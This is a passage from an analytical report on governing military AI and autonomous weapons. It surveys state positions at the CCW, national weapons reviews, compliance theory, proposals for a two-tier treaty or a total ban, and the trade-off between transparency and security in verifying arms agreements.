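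Rapid change can also be a reason to hurry. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch chair of the CCW expert group, told Reuters in March 2026 that if states wait, "we will be overtaken by technological developments", according to a report in ThePrint. His country sponsors the leading set of voluntary norms, but he evidently does not see them as a reason to postpone other rules.

The UN Secretary-General's Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters expects confidence-building measures on emerging technologies to "remain incremental and non-binding in the near term". The United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026) gives the Board's interim findings from meetings in January and June, with full recommendations due in June 2027. The Board suggests voluntary declarations, incident notifications, crisis communication channels and common terminology. For military AI, it also suggests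 common testing standards and help for states with fewer technical resources. It wants these measures to complement existing frameworks rather than replace them.

The Board reasons that small practical steps can work even where states cannot reach a broader political agreement. In its discussion of nuclear risks, it distinguishes trust, which often takes sustained political investment, from confidence, which can exist between states that distrust each other. For example, India and Pakistan promise not to attack each other's nuclear installations under a 1988 agreement that the Board cites, and they have exchanged lists of these sites every January since 1992, through several military crises. But the agreement is a binding treaty, so it is better evidence for modest measures than for voluntary ones.

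Some of the Board's findings count against relying on such measures alone. States tend to drop out of stand-alone measures, and participation in the UN's reports on military spending has fluctuated. The UN Register of Conventional Arms has held its value better, partly because its reporting fits with that of the Arms Trade Treaty. But a measure tied to a treaty weakens if the treaty ends. The Board also concludes that transparency alone is no longer enough to hold states to account.

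Several of the Board's members thought the law was adequate and the main problem was a lack of implementation, enforcement and compliance. Governments that oppose new rules could cite this view, but it also weakens their position. If the rules are adequate and states still break them, the remedy has to be better compliance, which these governments want to leave to each state.

### Relying on humanitarian law

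Humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish between military targets and civilians, to call off attacks that would harm civilians excessively relative to the military gain, and to take precautions. These rules apply whatever the technology, and states generally agree that they cover AI but disagree about whether they are enough. The United States, Russia, Israel and India are wary of new restrictions, but they give different reasons.

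In its October 2025 statement to the UN General Assembly's First Committee, the United States (2025) called the CCW expert group the best forum for discussing autonomous weapons and asked more governments to endorse its Draft Articles, which Czechia had just joined ten other states in supporting. The United States said little about its reasons there, but it had explained in a 2024 submission that the articles rest on the idea that humanitarian law already provides the prohibitions and regulations, and that states should spell out how these apply to such weapons.

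American delegates argued the point more fully in Geneva. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an analysis from a law-of-war centre at the US military academy, finds three recurring arguments in their interventions:

- the law already demands human judgement where it matters, such as in deciding whether harm to civilians would be excessive;
- a fixed standard of human control could hamper American forces against adversaries that face no such limit;
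- commanders, operators and the people who approve a weapon remain responsible for it, however autonomous it is.

The United States also argues that no single standard fits every weapon. A system that shoots down incoming drones may need less human input than an armed drone circling over a city. In March 2026 the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care".

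The argument about adversaries is largely about compliance. A limit is most dangerous to the state that observes it when a rival rejects or secretly breaks it. Inspections could reduce the fear of secret violations, but the United States has favoured voluntary exchanges of practice.

The Lieber Institute analysis is sympathetic to American flexibility but doubts that human judgement will last through a long war. It cites accounts from Gaza that Israeli operators often spent only about twenty seconds on each person a system called Lavender had marked as a target. The analysis acknowledges that American doctrine differs. Lavender was also not an autonomous weapon, because it proposed targets but did not attack them. Still, the accounts show how an army could keep a human in charge of every decision while giving that person little time to think.

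Russia rejects new rules most firmly. In its 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General, it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions or for adapting existing law. It argued that AI weapons can reduce mistakes caused by an operator's mental or physical state, and so lower the risk to civilians. In a position paper for the June 2026 exchanges, the Russian Federation (2026) called talks on restrictions premature until states agree on basic terms, including what "AI" means. It also opposed "arbitrary international oversight" and discriminatory export controls.

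The position paper opposes voluntary norms just as strongly. It calls the REAIM summits destructive because a limited group of countries would write standards there and then impose them on everyone else. It also argues that the concept of "responsible" use does not settle who judges a state's conduct or by what criteria. This is a fair criticism of the REAIM texts, but Russia would leave the same judgement to each state, along with decisions about how to exercise human control and regulate companies. Russia's 2025 submission asserts that its armed forces adhere strictly to humanitarian law but gives outsiders no way to check.

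Russia's position on reliability is also a little odd. In both of its papers, Russia lists greater reliability as a way to keep weapons under human control, yet objects to including reliability in international discussions on the grounds that it is not a legal concept. Presumably Russia accepts reliability as an engineering goal but does not want it to become a standard that other states could use to judge Russian weapons.

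In its milder 2025 submission, Israel did not claim that existing law is sufficient. It asked for a "pragmatic, balanced and incremental approach" and warned against stigmatising a technology that might help armies follow the law. Israel had recently endorsed the American-led Political Declaration on military AI, and it recommended many of the same measures, including legal reviews and oversight by senior officials. This puts it close to the supporters of voluntary norms. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts Israel among about a dozen opponents of a binding treaty.

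India leaves more room for new rules. Its 2025 *UNSG Submission* held that the main principles of humanitarian law apply to all means of warfare, "those of the past, present and future", wording that echoes the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. India also supported collective efforts to "appropriately regulate" military AI, provided that they cover uses and not the technology itself, respect national jurisdiction and leave developing countries free to use AI for civilian purposes. India (2025) stressed when explaining its vote on autonomous weapons that November that the CCW expert group was working on an instrument without deciding in advance what kind it would be.

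In a separate explanation of its vote on military AI, India (2025) refused to accept obligations under human rights law in armed conflict. Russia also wants to keep human rights law out of the discussion. Excluding it affects compliance because many human rights treaties have a court or committee that can hear complaints against a state, while humanitarian law has few such bodies.

Austria disagreed with the whole approach at a CCW meeting in September 2026. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate wanted legal clarity to avoid "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" that could undermine the law. Supporters of existing law can reply that the CCW group's agreed elements already provide some common interpretation, and that a treaty would need interpreting too.

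Some of their language appeared in drafts at the review conference in November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written by a supporter of a treaty, describes a draft under which a new instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add rules only "where necessary". In the end, the conference agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left its content and legal status open.

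### How states review new weapons

Supporters of existing law offer legal review of new weapons as their main practical control. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires any party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

Russia is a party to the protocol, but the United States, Israel and India are not. Article 36 therefore does not bind those three by treaty, and lawyers disagree about whether customary law creates the same duty. The United States reviews its weapons under its own defence rules. The argument that existing law is enough thus depends partly on policies that a government could change by itself.

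Practice varies between countries, but a thorough review usually involves these steps:

1. The office that wants the weapon gives the lawyers a description of its purpose, how it works and how it injures people, along with test results.
2. The lawyers check whether a specific rule bans it outright, as one does for permanently blinding lasers.
3. If no specific ban applies, they consider the general rules. They ask whether the weapon would cause injuries that serve no military purpose, and whether troops can aim it at a military target and limit its effects.
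4. They approve the weapon, approve it with conditions, ask for changes or reject it.
5. If engineers later make a significant change, the lawyers review it again.

For example, an army might want a drone that finds and attacks armoured vehicles without further orders. Suppose that in tests it picks the wrong vehicle once in 500 attacks in the desert, but once in 20 near farms, because its sensors confuse tractors with tanks. The army's lawyers might approve it for open desert and forbid its use near farms. But humanitarian law sets no permitted error rate, so lawyers in another country could look at the same results and decide differently.

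A review also covers only the conditions the lawyers expect. Approving the drone would not make every later attack with it lawful, because a commander might still send it to a place full of tractors. Software like Lavender may not be reviewed at all, since governments disagree about whether a program that recommends targets counts as a weapon or means of warfare.

States seldom publish the results of their weapons reviews. Russia correctly points out in its 2026 position paper that Article 36 does not prescribe a review method or require states to report their findings, and it welcomes this as flexibility. States also have practical reasons for secrecy. An enemy that learned the drone's error rate near farms could use it to decide where to park its tanks. Manufacturers also want to protect their designs, which the CCW GGE on LAWS allowed for in its December 2025 draft. Governments may also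 fear that a published restriction would be used as evidence against them if their troops ignored it.

Because of this secrecy, outsiders cannot easily tell a rigorous review from a formality. The REAIM texts encourage governments to share their review methods, which is safer than sharing the results. A foreign expert could then see whether the lawyers ask sensible questions, but would still have to trust the answers.

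### Compliance and easy promises

Both approaches assume that states will mostly keep their commitments without an outside body to check them. Scholars of international relations have debated this assumption since the 1990s.

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argued that states usually comply with treaties. Governments negotiate treaties that suit their interests, their officials find it easier to follow settled rules than to reconsider them constantly, and most governments feel some obligation to keep their word. When states fall short, the cause is more often ambiguous wording, a lack of capacity or the time that change takes than deliberate cheating. Chayes and Chayes therefore preferred to manage compliance through openness, help and settling disputes, and they thought sanctions were usually costly and ineffective.

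This theory suits much of the work on military AI. "Appropriate" human judgement is ambiguous, and a small defence ministry may have nobody who can test a neural network. Shared definitions and training would help with both problems. But the theory depends on states knowing a good deal about one another's conduct. Under the Political Declaration, states may never learn which others have fallen behind on their commitments, or why.

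George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* They accepted that compliance is generally high but thought this was mainly because most agreements require little of states. They measured an agreement's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. States have more to gain by cheating on deeper agreements, so these agreements need stronger enforcement.

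Suppose a state gains *G* by breaking a promise and loses *L* if others detect the breach and punish it, which happens with probability *p*. A state that considers only its own advantage will keep the promise if *p × L* is at least *G*. If *G* is 10 and *L* is 15, *p* must be at least two-thirds. If *G* is zero, the state will keep its promise even without inspectors or penalties.

Endorsing the Political Declaration changed almost nothing about how the United States handles autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023 already required these weapons to undergo realistic testing and legal review. A few weeks after the update, the United States launched the declaration and promised, among other things, to test its military AI and take steps such as legal reviews. For autonomous weapons, it could keep those promises by continuing to follow the directive.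 A survey of compliance would count both promises as kept, even though the United States would have acted the same way without the declaration.

The declaration may still have been worthwhile, mostly for its effect on other countries, since a government with no review procedure might set one up after endorsing it. In the United States, the public promise could make it slightly more awkward for a later administration to drop the directive. Measuring the declaration's effect would require comparing what each endorsing state did before and after it signed up.

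Humanitarian law requires more of armies than a declaration that mostly describes existing practice. An army that calls off a strike because too many civilians are nearby may let an enemy commander escape, so it can gain a lot by breaking the rules. By the logic of Downs and his colleagues, the law therefore needs stronger enforcement than such a declaration does. The Advisory Board reports that respect for international law, including the protection of civilians, is eroding, which fits their argument better than it fits the optimism of Chayes and Chayes.

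Chemical disarmament offers some support to both sides. States gave up weapons they had already built, one of the deepest commitments a state can make, and did so under the most intrusive inspections in arms control. But Russia struggled to pay for destroying its huge stockpile and missed its deadlines. Inspectors could confirm what it had destroyed, but to finish, it needed technical help and money, some of which came from the United States and other countries.

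## The case for a binding treaty and the case for disarmament

Many governments and campaigners want more than voluntary norms and national weapons reviews. Most seek a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and limit the rest. A smaller group wants armed forces to give up AI altogether. People often confuse the two positions because both groups oppose "killer robots" and call their work disarmament, and because some organisations take part in both.

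### A treaty in two tiers

The best-known supporters of a treaty are the ICRC, UN Secretary-General António Guterres, Austria and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 270 non-governmental organisations. Guterres has called autonomous weapons "morally repugnant" and "politically unacceptable" (JURIST, *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules*, 2026). In 2023 he and the president of the ICRC asked states to agree on a treaty by 2026, and they repeated the appeal in August 2026. Austria has done much of the diplomatic work. It hosted an international conference in 2024 and, with a varied group of states, sponsored General Assembly resolutions in 2023, 2024 and 2025, as recorded in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026).

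The treaty would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects a commander cannot anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. It would place limits on all other autonomous weapons. "The aim is not to ban all autonomous weapons", according to the ICRC (2026).

Supporters give different reasons for banning weapons that target people. In its working paper for the CCW expert group, the ICRC found it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks. The law protects civilians, as well as soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, and a sensor may fail to recognise them. The ICRC also expects that police forces, armed groups and criminals could acquire these weapons.

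Stop Killer Robots' *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2024) argues on moral grounds for banning weapons that select people by sensor data, even if humans kept meaningful control over them, because such targeting reduces people to objects. A sensor that could reliably recognise surrender would weaken much of the legal argument for a ban but not this moral one. The ICRC might also keep its position in that case, because it has ethical concerns too.

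The second tier would cover weapons that attack objects. The ICRC would limit their targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, because a civilian bus may become a lawful target while it carries troops and stop being one an hour later. Stop Killer Robots would also require users to understand how a weapon works, limit where and for how long it operates, and be able to explain its effects after an attack.

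Some weapons already in service would probably remain legal. *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Docherty, 2020), a paper prepared for the campaign, gives Israel's Iron Dome and the American Phalanx as examples. Both shoot down incoming rockets or missiles within tight limits, and a person can override them.

It is less clear whether a ban should cover weapons that use machine learning. Docherty thought the prohibitions should cover weapons too complex for their users to understand, "like those that apply force based on machine learning". Read literally, this would rule out most modern target recognition software, since engineers train it on examples and can't fully trace how it reaches each result. The ICRC's more recent standard, that the functions for identifying, selecting and attacking targets be "adequately predictable and reliable", is easier to meet. A system based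 on machine learning might meet it in some conditions.

### Compliance duties in the proposals

Supporters of a treaty have worked out what it should prohibit in far more detail than how anyone would check compliance. The ICRC's working paper calls for testing in realistic and varied conditions, but not for inspectors, meetings of parties or reports to other states.

Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV*, a March 2026 statement to the CCW group, called for making the compliance section of the draft text legally binding. It proposed deleting the phrase "in addition to their legal obligations", which implied that the measures in the section were not themselves obligations. But these measures were mostly internal, so making them binding would not by itself have let other states see the results.

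Docherty's longer list includes reports that would help independent monitors, regular meetings of the parties, and national laws with criminal penalties. It also includes "rigorous verification measures", but Docherty does not explain what inspectors would look at or what powers they would have.

Argentina and ten other states' *Draft Protocol VI* (2022) turned many of the same ideas into treaty language. The draft would add a protocol to the CCW, and its parties would have to:

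- pass laws and take other steps to prevent and suppress violations by people, or on territory, under their control;
- review weapons when they are developed or modified, including when a system changes through its own learning;
- register and track autonomous weapons so that commanders and manufacturers can be held accountable;
- guard against hacking, diversion and acquisition by terrorists;
- report every year on their compliance and hold an annual conference;
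- consult one another about problems, if necessary through the UN Secretary-General.

Under the draft, the CCW's Implementation Support Unit would circulate the annual reports before each conference but have no power to question them. If a report looked false, another party could raise the matter at the conference, but nobody would investigate. The draft still provides considerably more than the CCW elements adopted in September 2026, since other parties would at least have written statements to compare with what they learned elsewhere.

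The draft's wording is less careful than its list of duties. Its main prohibition covers a weapon only if it is designed to attack outside meaningful human control and its use also fails to comply with humanitarian law or the "dictates of public conscience". A government could therefore argue that a weapon with no human control was permitted because its use was lawful. The draft also requires transparency about all aspects of a weapon's development, including national reviews, but then makes sharing information about reviews voluntary, and most defence ministries would presumably rely on the voluntary clause.

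### How a treaty might work without inspectors

Supporters think a treaty could change what governments buy, largely through national law, even if no inspector ever visited a factory. Suppose an army wants a drone that hunts foot soldiers, but its country has joined a treaty and criminalized such weapons. The defense ministry's lawyers would have to reject the specification, and its purchasing office could not invite bids without asking companies to break the law. An engineer who discovered the project could report it to a prosecutor or a journalist.

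Companies would also know in advance what they could not sell to governments that had joined the treaty. The ICRC argues that rules would give developers clarity, reduce their legal risks and help them avoid costly redesigns. A manufacturer might then design a drone that recognises vehicles but not people, so that it could sell the same product to many customers.

Publicity would increase a state's losses from breaking the treaty. Docherty expects clear bans to make monitoring and enforcement easier and to create a stigma against the banned weapons. For example, a state that would gain 10 by cheating and lose 15 if caught will comply if the chance of detection is at least two-thirds. If exposure also made the state lose export orders and military cooperation, raising its total loss to 30, a one-third chance would be enough. But a bigger penalty does little if the breach is unlikely to be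 noticed.

Autonomous weapons are harder to identify than most weapons that states have banned. Someone who finds a landmine can tell what it is. But Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) acknowledges that autonomous weapons are not a class like landmines, because a weapon qualifies if its users set it to choose targets from sensor data. The same drone might wait for an operator's approval one day and attack without it the next, and the damage would look the same.

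The ban on targeting people would probably be the easiest part of a treaty to enforce in this way. A sales brochure, a training manual or a captured drone with software that recognises human figures would suggest a violation, although a drone that needs an operator's approval might carry the same software. Proving from such evidence that human control had not been "meaningful" would be much harder.

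The argument is also stronger for countries with independent courts and a free press, where officials who approve an illegal weapon risk their careers. A government that has decided to cheat can classify the contract, and in many countries it also controls the prosecutors.

### The powers that would stay outside

A treaty could fail to bind the most powerful armies. According to Løvold, Russia and the United States blocked a mandate to negotiate binding rules at the CCW review conference in November 2026. If Ukraine joined a treaty without them, it would have to accept limits that Russia had refused, even though the two countries are at war.

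Supporters reply that willing states should go ahead anyway. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counts 130 countries in favour of a binding treaty. It also cites Article 8 of the CCW, under which a majority of the parties, currently 65, can have the UN convene a negotiating conference open to all states. By August 2026, 66 parties had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text.

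That looks like enough, but Bruun and colleagues note that 42 of these states did not specify in their joint statement of September 2025 whether the new instrument should be legally binding. Article 8 also requires states to adopt a new protocol in the same manner as the convention itself, which they adopted by consensus in 1980. An opponent that attended the conference might therefore claim a veto there too. Negotiating a treaty outside the CCW, as states did for cluster munitions in the Oslo Process, would avoid this problem.

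Supporters also expect a treaty to affect countries that never join it. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) argues that the stigma from a clear ban can influence both those countries and armed groups.

Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC hold that humanitarian law already implicitly requires human control and judgement. If they are right, a treaty that spells out this requirement would describe a duty that Russia and the United States already have, even if they did not join it. The United States rejects this reading and treats control and judgement as useful guidance. A treaty among other states could not settle that dispute, but it would give courts and military lawyers a text to cite.

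The two-tier design also lets countries join without giving up as much military capability. A country that accepted the ICRC's version could still use autonomous weapons against an invader's tanks, missiles and radars. It would give up autonomous attacks on infantry, which is a serious loss when the enemy advances on foot, as Russian troops often do in Ukraine. At least at first, a treaty without the major powers would probably affect what its members buy more than it would restrain the armies that most worry its supporters.

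### Rejecting military AI altogether

The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), which has opposed war since its founding in 1915, wants a global prohibition on the military use of AI. *WILPF Inputs to the UN Secretary-General’s Report on Artificial Intelligence* (Acheson, 2025) gives WILPF's reasons and covers targeting software, surveillance and other uses as well as autonomous weapons.

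Acheson first responds to a common argument for military AI, that machines would obey the law better than soldiers because they have no emotions. Acheson replies that emotions also hold soldiers back, since a soldier may feel mercy or refuse an order, while a machine would carry out its program. Deciding whether an attack is justified also takes the judgement to apply principles and experience to a particular situation, which Acheson thinks no amount of data can supply.

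Part of this case rests on AI's mistakes, and that part is out of date. Acheson cites a 2024 report that AI was worse than people "in every way at summarising information", but models have improved enormously since then. The argument about mercy does not depend on how well models summarise information, and neither does Acheson's concern that AI, like armed drones, will make war easier to start by keeping the attacker's own soldiers out of danger.

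Another concern is bias, which can enter through the data, design choices and repeated use, as the results of one round feed into the next. Engineers might correct some of this with better data, but Acheson points out that armies may build in a bias on purpose, for example by treating every man of fighting age as a likely militant. More accurate software would apply such a rule more efficiently. According to a magazine investigation that the submission cites, human supervision of Israel's Lavender system amounted to checking that the person it had marked was male.

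Acheson argues that AI tends to expand from watching people to targeting them because each new use brings in more money for the companies that sell it. Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent company won about $28 billion from military budgets between 2018 and 2022. The American company Anduril started in 2017 with border security contracts, moved on to surveillance and attack drones, and later announced a factory that could make tens of thousands of autonomous systems and weapons a year.

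Governments add to the pressure by competing. France created a military AI agency in 2024 with a yearly budget of €300 million, China heavily supports its programmes, and India and the United States are cooperating on AI-enabled drones. The governments that would have to write and enforce any rules are also the industry's customers. Acheson concludes that "governance is insufficient in the face of the profits and power" that developers seek, and that only prohibition will be enough.

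Not all of these concerns support a total ban. The arguments about judgement and bias are mainly about decisions to watch, detain or kill people, and states could ban AI from those decisions while still allowing it in an army's warehouses. The case for a total ban depends on the claim that harmless uses will lead to harmful ones. Anduril did expand from surveillance to weapons, but it was selling security technology from the start. Profit doesn't always defeat regulation either. States banned chemical weapons and sent inspectors into chemical plants even though the industry is huge.

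### Where the two views part

The difference is easiest to see with particular systems. The table applies each position to four of them.

| System | Two-tier treaty | WILPF's prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| AI drone that finds and attacks people by itself | Banned | Banned |
| AI drone that finds and attacks tanks by itself | Allowed within limits | Banned |
| Lavender, which proposed people as targets for humans to approve | Not covered | Banned |
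| AI software that schedules repairs to army trucks | Not covered | Banned |

Treaty supporters accept that armies will use AI and want the law to keep people in control of force. Docherty assured governments that the proposed ban would not hinder autonomous military technology that is not a weapon. WILPF would see this assurance as a concession, because if AI expands from one use to the next, rules for acceptable uses give the industry a secure base from which to expand and make the problem look under control.

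Many of the treaty's supporters cite Lavender as a warning, but it falls outside their own definition of an autonomous weapon. Stop Killer Robots (2026) tried to address this at the REAIM summit in February 2026, where it called for binding law on military AI more widely and opposed any military tool that reduces a person to a data point for killing. That objection would cover Lavender but not AI used for truck repairs, which puts the campaign somewhere between the ICRC and WILPF.

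WILPF rejects military AI but still follows the narrower talks, since a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would achieve part of what it wants. Acheson (2026) reported on the CCW group's draft in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, written for WILPF's disarmament programme.

### Whether a total ban could be defined and checked

AI may be too broad to prohibit. Project Ploughshares, which supports limits on military AI, notes that armed forces can use it for targeting, cyberattacks, logistics and communications, and that many of the technologies are not weapons in themselves. It considers preventive bans hard to achieve even for a single weapon, and its main example of success is the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. It therefore favours banning particular uses of AI, such as letting weapons select and attack people.

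The CCW talks suggest how hard it would be to agree on a definition. Bruun and colleagues report that in 2025, after more than a decade of talks, states were still arguing about whether an autonomous weapon must "identify" a target as well as select and attack it. India, Japan and Singapore wanted all three functions in the definition, partly to exclude guided missiles. Most other states thought that selecting a target already included identifying it. Negotiators of a ban on all military AI would need to settle many more cases, including spam filters in a defence ministry's email, diagnostic software in a field hospital and route planning for supply lorries.

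Acheson's submission neither defines AI nor explains how to verify a ban. Diplomats could borrow the general purpose criterion from the Chemical Weapons Convention and prohibit AI for any military purpose, but they would still have to decide what counts as AI. WILPF's proposal also has no exceptions like the permitted purposes that help the chemical rule to work. Verification would be even harder, because an army can run the same model on the same commercial servers as a bank.

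WILPF's recommendations come closest to an answer. WILPF wants states to pass national laws against military AI, technology workers to pledge never to help develop it, and banks and pension funds to stop investing in it. Workers could be especially useful, since they may know what a system is for long before any foreign government does. But pledges are fragile, and Acheson's own evidence includes Google dropping its promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. Investors would also struggle to avoid military AI, because its suppliers include some of the world's largest companies, which sell mostly to civilians.

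WILPF also recommends reducing the number of data centres and the overall use of AI, mainly for environmental reasons. Outsiders could count large data centres more easily than they could check what an army's software does, because the buildings are big and use a lot of electricity. But fewer data centres would also mean less computing power for hospitals and universities, and a government could still reserve what remained for its armed forces.

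## Whether compliance can be checked

Checking whether a rival complies with an agreement usually means looking at things it would rather hide, including some unrelated to the agreement. An inspector searching an air base for banned missiles may also learn where the guards stand and how many aircraft can fly. Emerging technologies often make this problem worse, because the proof of compliance may lie in software that a state counts among its most valuable secrets. Several research groups think new methods could prove compliance without revealing those secrets, and a few had begun testing by late 2026.

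### Why states refuse inspections

Two rivals that agreed to limit their weapons would both save money, but they seldom do so. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse inspections thorough enough to rule out secret cheating because inspectors would also discover their weaknesses. They consider the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time.

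They set out the argument in a model with two states, one that might arm in secret and one that watches it. An agreement has to meet two requirements:

- transparency, meaning that the watching state is likely enough to detect cheating that cheating does not pay;
- security, meaning that the watching state does not learn so much that it would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the agreement.

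Let τ be the probability that monitoring detects a secret build-up in a given period. An agreement with inspections is possible only if some level of monitoring satisfies

τ_min ≤ τ ≤ τ_max

The minimum monitoring needed to detect cheating is higher when a state could arm quickly or would gain a lot by doing so. The maximum monitoring a state will accept is lower when inspectors would pick up a lot of other useful information. If the minimum is above the maximum, no inspection arrangement will satisfy both sides. States can avoid this problem when their own satellites and spies provide the minimum without inspections.

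The model also implies that if inspections revealed all cheating and nothing else, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting the weapon. The other state would notice a build-up at once and respond just as it would have without an agreement. The cheating state would be no better off than in an open arms race, and both sides would lose the savings from the agreement.

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three historical periods. Between the world wars, the Washington and London naval treaties limited large warships without inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident of hearing about any new one. Armies and air forces were harder to watch, because France could quickly call up trained conscripts, and factories that made commercial aircraft could switch to bombers. Limits on these forces would have required inspections,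 which Britain opposed, partly because they would have shown how far its stocks of war material had run down. France relied on a British guarantee against German attack and might have stopped believing in it after seeing this. The powers never agreed on limits for armies or air forces.

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is a harsher example. To verify that Saddam Hussein had given up his weapons programmes, inspectors needed to visit his palaces and question the office that had hidden the programmes and was also in charge of his personal security. The United States was then helping his opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing visits to these places, and many American officials took the obstruction as a sign that it was hiding weapons.

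Coe and Vaynman conclude that the United States and Iraq would have avoided the 2003 war if not for the trade-off between transparency and security. Recordings of Saddam's meetings support their account of his motives. Their claim about the war is harder to accept, because the US government was already trying to remove him and might not have settled for disarmament.

The third period, the Cold War, shows that negotiators can ease the trade-off. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it could not accept such inspections at its own sites. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty gave inspectors narrower access. American officials also devised a sensor for a missile factory's gate that could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of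 permitted missiles.

These cases give good reason to think the trade-off matters, but they cannot show how often it decides the outcome. Although the arms races in the three periods account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, some of the talks during them may have failed for other reasons, such as a government's wish to stay ahead.

Coe and Vaynman suggest that three things could make agreements easier. The first is a neutral inspectorate that reports only whether a state complies, although Iraq's experience shows why a state might not trust it to keep secrets. The second is better sensors, which could let states see more from outside. The third is open societies, which are easier to watch because their newspapers and parliaments already publish much of the information a spy would look for.

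An agreement may also depend on exempting some sites from inspection. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Critics called this a loophole, but Coe and Vaynman argue that Iran would probably have refused a stricter deal because access to the bases might have given the United States a list of targets.

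### A numerical example

As an invented example, suppose a state gains 20 by secretly breaking an agreement and loses 50 if inspectors catch it. It will comply if they have at least a 20/50, or 40%, chance of catching it.

Suppose also that mutual restraint is worth 15 to this state, because it saves money and makes war less likely. If inspections that reach 40% also expose secrets worth 5, the state still gains 10 from the agreement, so the agreement can hold. But if inspectors have to read a weapon's targeting software, they might expose secrets worth 30. The state would then be 15 worse off and would refuse the agreement, even if it never meant to cheat.

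A better inspection method could save the agreement. If it reached 40% while exposing secrets worth only 10, the state would be 5 better off. Most technical proposals for AI are meant to achieve this kind of improvement.

Detecting violations does not deter cheating if the response is too weak. If other states only complain, the loss from getting caught might fall from 50 to 15. Cheating would then be worthwhile even if inspectors caught every violation, because the gain of 20 would exceed the loss. In Coe and Vaynman's model, perfect monitoring always makes an agreement possible because the monitoring state stops rewarding a cheat as soon as it detects one, but real governments sometimes discover a violation and carry on as before.

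### How the technology affects the trade-off

Two properties of a technology strongly affect these numbers. The first is how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. If the two look alike, inspectors need to see more to have the same chance of detecting a violation. The second is how deeply the technology is embedded in the economy and the armed forces. If it is widely used, an inspector checking one use will learn about many others.

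States have often coped with one of these difficulties at a time. Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb, but nuclear technology is fairly isolated from other technology. During the 1967 negotiations over the Non-Proliferation Treaty, West Germany worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from its nuclear companies, but it had little reason to fear that they would learn much about its tanks. Warships are the reverse case, because navies and shipping companies use ships for many purposes, but a battleship is easy to recognise.

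Agreements are much harder to reach when a technology's military and civilian uses are difficult to tell apart and the technology is also deeply embedded. The table shows how these two properties apply to five examples.

| Technology | Can outsiders tell what it is for? | What else might inspectors learn? | Prospects for checking a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missile in a silo | Usually | Some details of the nuclear force | Good |
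| Satellite | Often not | Military surveillance and commercial designs | Poor for what it can do, better for destructive tests |
| Biological laboratory | Often not | Trade secrets and defences against disease | Poor |
| Cyber tool | Rarely, before someone uses it | The software flaw that makes it work | Very poor |
| Autonomous weapon | They can see that it is a weapon, but not whether a human approves each attack | How it recognises targets | Fair for numbers, poor for human control |

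Limits on long-range missiles became easier to check between the mid-1960s and the early 1970s. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on these missiles, but Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still launched from open pads. The two countries then limited their missile launchers in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks without any inspectors. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites, but the new differences between missiles and space rockets probably helped too, because sharper photographs are of limited use if the two look the same.

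Satellites became harder to check over time. Early ones had narrow tasks and were fairly easy to identify. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also damage it, and armies and companies were coming to depend on satellites for everyday work. American and Soviet negotiators failed several times to agree on limits on anti-satellite weapons. The Soviets wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as such a weapon, and the Americans could not find an acceptable way to prove that it was not. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a full ban and that the necessary inspections might expose sensitive information.

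Biological laboratories pose similar problems, which the United States cited when it rejected the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001. A small sample of a pathogen can also grow into a large one within days. Chemical companies feared for their trade secrets too, and obtained limits on how OPCW inspectors could work. But those inspectors often look for known substances in quantities large enough for war, which is easier than judging why a laboratory keeps a small culture of bacteria.

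A cyber tool is an extreme case, because it often depends on a software flaw that its target does not know about. Showing the tool to a rival would let the rival repair the flaw, so an inspection could make the tool useless. A state might agree to an inspection if it wanted to give up the tool, but not if the agreement only limited how many such tools it could keep.

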